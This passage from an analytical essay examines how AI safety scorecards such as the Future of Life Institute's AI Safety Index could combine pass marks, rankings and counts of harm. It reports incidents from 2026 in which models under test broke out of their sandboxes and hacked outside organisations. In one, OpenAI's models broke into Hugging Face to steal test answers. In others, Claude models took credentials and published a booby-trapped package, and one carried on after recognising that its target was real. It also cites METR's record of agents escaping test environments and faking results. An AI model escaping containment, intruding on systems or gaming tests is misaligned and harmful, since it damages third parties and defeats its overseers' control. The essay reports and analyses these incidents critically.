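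The last option is to define the limits in terms of capabilities and safeguards rather than probabilities. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety regulation. A regulator could require any model that scores above a certain level on a biology test to have safeguards of a certain strength. Inspectors could check the score and the safeguards without agreeing on how many people would attempt an attack. The FAA similarly requires design features for cabin equipment.

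But somebody has to choose the score and the strength of the safeguards, and that choice is hard to defend without at least a rough idea of the risk. Otherwise the regulator might adopt whatever scores and safeguards the leading companies already have, which would make the standard relative again. A capability limit can also miss changes in the total risk, because every company still complies if ten developers release models just below the threshold or if the number of attackers rises tenfold.

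The framework by Campos and colleagues combines the two approaches by using a risk estimate to set limits on capability and safeguards, in the form of paired danger signals and safeguard levels. A regulator could choose the pairs cautiously from a rough estimate and enforce only the pairs. It would then have to revise the estimate regularly, since a threshold based on 100 attempts a year would be too lenient if the number rose to 1,000.

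## Counting harm, and combining a pass mark with a ranking

Counting harm that has already happened doesn't require guesses about the future, as estimating risk does. Events in the summer of 2026 allowed a rough test of whether such a count would agree with grades for safety practices. In early July, the Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index, which graded nine companies. Over the next three months, it came out that models from four of them had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

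### The break-ins

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had got into some of the company's internal datasets and taken several credentials. Staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and informed law enforcement, but they didn't know whose agent it was.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that restricted their internet access, used it to get out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. They also used four accounts on four other services.

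OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm.

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
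- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Meta's case became public in early August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said Irregular had accidentally given one of its models internet access, and the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed this in September.

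| Company | Place and score in July | What its models broke into | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, 2.66 | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed its tests and reported the result |
| OpenAI | 2nd, 2.28 | Hugging Face, and four accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face reported the attack, then OpenAI identified its models |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, 2.01 | Three companies | Google confirmed it about four months later |
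| Meta | 4th, 1.32 | One outside service | Meta confirmed a press report |

(An A is worth 4.0 on this scale, a C 2.0 and an F 0.)

These four companies have the highest grades in the index. The reports don't name any of the other five, so a ranking based only on these break-ins would put the top four at the bottom.

### What a harm score would have missed

A harm score published in July would not have shown this. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. By then, Anthropic's first break-in and Google's had already happened, but the public didn't know about them. Anthropic didn't know about its own until it looked, and the two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything.

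The July index included a new indicator for major safety incidents. It is one of nine indicators in "current harms", one of the six areas, or domains, in which the index grades companies. Its entries would be hard to turn into a number. For xAI, the Future of Life Institute cites researchers who found that the company's Grok chatbot made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. For OpenAI, it lists lawsuits from families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death. For Mistral, it lists a theft of source code in which Mistral was the victim.

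The most difficult entry concerns a missile strike that killed at least 175 people, mostly young girls, at a school in Minab, Iran. The Washington Post reported that the US military may have used Anthropic's Claude in selecting the target. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Those deaths would outweigh everything else on Anthropic's record if a harm score counted them, so the score would depend mainly on that one decision. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, sees a contradiction between the reported link and Anthropic's first place. But a company can have better practices than its rivals and still contribute to a terrible outcome, which is a reason to publish the records of practices and harms separately.

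Even simple incidents are difficult to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents that has two entries for Meta's break-in, so anyone who simply counted entries would count it twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered another company's systems and classes this as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. Both summaries are labelled "AI generated".

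### Why the best-graded companies had the incidents

One explanation is that these companies have more capable models. OpenAI's models escaped by finding a flaw nobody had known about, which a weaker model probably couldn't have done. Greater capability explains less of what happened at Anthropic, whose models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

The companies may also do more testing. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a company that carried out only 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing any break-in. As with emissions, the total better measures the damage, while the rate better measures how careful the company is. But the rate is rough, since four of the six runs affected the same organisation and Anthropic reviewed only runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

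Companies earn credit in the index's "risk assessment" domain for testing their models for dangerous abilities, and the institute ranks OpenAI first in that domain. None of the domain's six indicators covers whether a company keeps its models contained during the tests. A company could therefore improve its grade by running more tests, even if it ran them carelessly and put more outsiders at risk.

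Companies also differ in how much they disclose. A clean record may mean that a company had no incidents, didn't look for any, or didn't disclose them. Meta, for example, wouldn't give further details of what its model had done, according to an NPR report broadcast by the public radio station WUWM (2026). A scorecard that deducted points for every disclosed incident would reward companies for disclosing as little as possible.

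None of this excuses the companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a later technical report in which OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The companies' accounts also need checking. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity, but Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face's post.

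Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections before the tests and monitored the logs as they ran. Both precautions seem to require little effort compared with the harm they might have prevented. Judge Hand made the same argument about radios on tugboats.

Compulsory reporting would make the counts more comparable. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations and rejected "misconfigurations" as an excuse. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October a US government task force told one of its members to set up incident reporting.

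Someone also has to check the reports. The Decoder writes that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents misbehaved, such as by escaping from a test environment, faking results or doing something the user didn't want. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases. Until that happens, a scorecard could penalise a company more heavily for an incident that someone else revealed than for one it reported itself.

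### Exposure for AI developers

The index mostly grades how well a company manages danger. It has no separate score for what ESG raters call exposure, which is how dangerous the company's models would be without that management. A count of harm depends on both exposure and management but doesn't show how much each contributed.

MSCI's formula for a risk starts at 7, subtracts exposure and adds management. The following table applies it to two invented AI developers.

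| Developer | Exposure | Management | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable and careful | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Weak and careless | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| The careless developer after its models catch up | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The careless developer gets the better score. This may be correct about which company is more dangerous today, because a weak model can do only limited damage. It would be a bad guide to which company should build a more powerful model, as the last row shows. If the careless developer's exposure rose by one point every six months and nothing else changed, the two companies would have equal scores after six months, and the careless one would have the worse score after a year.

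The formula also assumes that one point of management always offsets one point of exposure. With AI, the danger might grow much faster than that. Suppose each extra point of exposure doubles the harm a model would do without safeguards, and that a management score of 7 prevents 70% of the harm and a score of 2 prevents 20%. The expected harm would then be proportional to:

- Careful developer: 2^9 × 0.3 = 153.6
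- Careless developer: 2^3 × 0.8 = 6.4

On these assumptions the careful developer does 24 times as much harm, but its score is only one point lower. Nobody knows the right exchange rate between exposure and management for AI, so it would be better to publish the two separately than to combine them into a single number based on a guess.

A grader could still use exposure to decide how much care to require. If the lowest acceptable score were 6, a developer with an exposure of 9 would need a management score of 8, and one with an exposure of 3 would need only a 2. The careful developer would fail by one point and the careless one would just pass. Campos and colleagues similarly pair danger signals with safeguard levels, so that a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. Some duties, such as reporting incidents, should probably apply at any level of exposure.

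### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French developer of open models, which users can download and modify, came last in July. It objected that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to a report by the news agency AFP carried by NDTV. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral many times but the company never answered its survey. His reply explains why the reviewers had little information, but it doesn't address whether the criteria are fair to open models.

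Mistral has a point about some of the criteria. The index covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and the survey asks whether the company can quickly return the model to an earlier version everywhere. Both are far easier if the model stays on the company's own servers. NDTV notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also produce open models. These three and Mistral hold four of the five lowest places in the index.

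But the institute's main advice to Mistral is to publish a safety framework and its governance structure, take existential safety seriously, and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Mistral could do all of this and still release open models. Z.ai, which did answer the survey, scored 0.88 to Mistral's 0.33.

Openness also affects exposure. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so a fair standard might require more checks before an open release. But open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. Z.ai would get no credit for this under a harm count.

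### Averages and pass marks

The institute averages its reviewers' grades in each of six domains and then averages the domain grades, so a strong grade in one domain can make up for a weak grade in another. A pass mark is a minimum that a company must meet whatever it scores elsewhere. The table compares the two approaches, using a C in every domain as the pass mark.

| Company | Published score | Average of the printed letters | Lowest domain grade | Domains with a C or better |
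|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | D+ | 5 of 6 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | D+ | 5 of 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | D | 4 of 6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | F | 0 of 6 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | F | 0 of 6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | F | 0 of 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | F | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | F | 0 of 6 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | F | 0 of 6 |

(The printed letters give lower averages because the institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, although a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the index's main table but a C+ in its text.)

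No company passes. Anthropic and OpenAI fall below the pass mark only on existential safety, Google DeepMind also falls below it on governance, and the other six fall below it in every domain.

The weakest domain has little effect on the average. If Anthropic's existential safety grade fell from a D+ to an F, its overall score would drop by 0.22 to 0.28 points, and it would still have a C+ and rank first. For a reader worried mainly about a catastrophe, it makes little sense to let good information sharing compensate for having no credible plan to control a very powerful AI.

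Pass marks have weaknesses too. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain and the company's average is exactly 2.0. If one reviewer had given a D instead of a C, the average would be 1.8 and the company would fail. OpenAI has a C in two domains, so a small change in opinion could raise its failures from one to three.

Using a C as the pass mark is also arbitrary. A pass mark needs a reason, such as a limit on risk, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't claim that a company with a C is safe enough. In the institute's December 2025 edition, one of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked for proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in a hundred million. Every company would fail if a reviewer applied that limit. Russell described it as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors, but it is 10,000 times stricter than the usual American figure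 for the risk of core damage.

### When every company fails

If a scorecard publishes only pass or fail and every company fails, no company gains by improving unless it improves enough to pass. Anthropic could raise its existential safety grade from a D+ to a C- and still fail. Mistral would have to improve in six domains before its published result changed, so it might decide not to start.

Lowering the pass mark to a D+ in every domain would let Anthropic and OpenAI pass, and lowering it to a D would also let Google DeepMind pass. But a grader who lowers the mark until somebody passes is grading on a curve, and a pass would no longer show that a company is safe enough.

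It would be better to keep the pass mark and publish how far each company is from it. One way to calculate the distance is:

Distance = the sum, over all domains, of 2.0 − the company's score, counting only domains below 2.0

Google DeepMind has a D (1.0) for existential safety and a C- (1.7) for governance, so its distance from passing is 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. Its B- for information sharing doesn't reduce the distance. The measure rewards improvement before a company passes and distinguishes narrow failures from large ones.

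But it gives no credit for doing better than a C. A rank with the average score as a tiebreaker would restore some of the incentive to do better.

### How developers responded to the index

Some companies have changed whether they answer the index's survey. In December 2025, the institute advised Meta to complete the survey. Meta did so for the July edition and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered for the December edition but not for the July one, and fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered both times, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't answer either time.

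Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so it can improve a grade by itself. Meta's grade in that domain rose from D- to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. These changes may reflect cooperation with the institute more than safety.

There are a few signs of changes outside the survey. In December, the institute noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy. By July, Anthropic had published it, and the company's governance grade had risen from B- to B.

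Companies have been slower to follow advice that would restrict them. In December the institute asked Anthropic and OpenAI to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones, and it had to ask again in July. Between the two editions, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Companies responded similarly to MSCI's letters about ESG ratings: they changed their governance practices but did not significantly change their capital spending.

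It isn't clear that the index caused any of these changes. The institute mentions a change of leadership at Meta and approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, either of which could have made companies publish more. A study comparing graded developers with similar ungraded ones, as Chatterji and Toffel did with KLD ratings, would provide stronger evidence.

A rival's disclosure seems to have prompted faster action. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found all three incidents by the following day. It then encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

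### A scorecard with a result, a distance and a rank

A scorecard could combine a pass mark with a ranking by publishing whether each company passed, how far it is from passing, and how it ranks among its peers. The table does this for Anthropic, Meta and xAI, using the letter grades printed in the index and a pass mark of C in every domain.

| | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Fail | Fail | Fail |
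| Distance to the pass mark, July 2026 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Distance to the pass mark, December 2025 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Domains below the pass mark, July 2026 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Rank by distance, July 2026 | 1st of 9 | 4th of 9 | 7th of 9 |

(The largest possible distance is 12. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at 0.7, and Anthropic's higher average puts it first.)

The pass-or-fail result should come first and be the most prominent, because the headline "Anthropic ranks first" gives a different impression from "Anthropic fails, but is closest to passing". The rank is useful to a business that has to choose a developer now.

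The distances also show changes that the pass/fail results don't. Meta and xAI were equally far from passing in December. By July, Meta had moved a point closer and xAI had moved 2.6 points further away, although both failed each time. Some of the movement may come from changes at the institute, since two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the "current harms" domain gained two indicators. Because the published scores are rounded, Anthropic's true distance could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The institute could publish more accurate distances from its unrounded scores.

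The same pass mark applies to all three companies because the index has no exposure score. If it had one, the grader could set a higher pass mark for companies with more dangerous models.

The record of harm should appear beside these figures and stay out of the average. Anthropic's record would list the three organisations its models broke into and note that the company found the incidents itself. Meta's would list the outside service and the company's refusal to give details, and xAI's would list the sexualised images of children. A reader can weigh these against each other, but neither the index nor ESG ratings provide a defensible rate for converting one into another.
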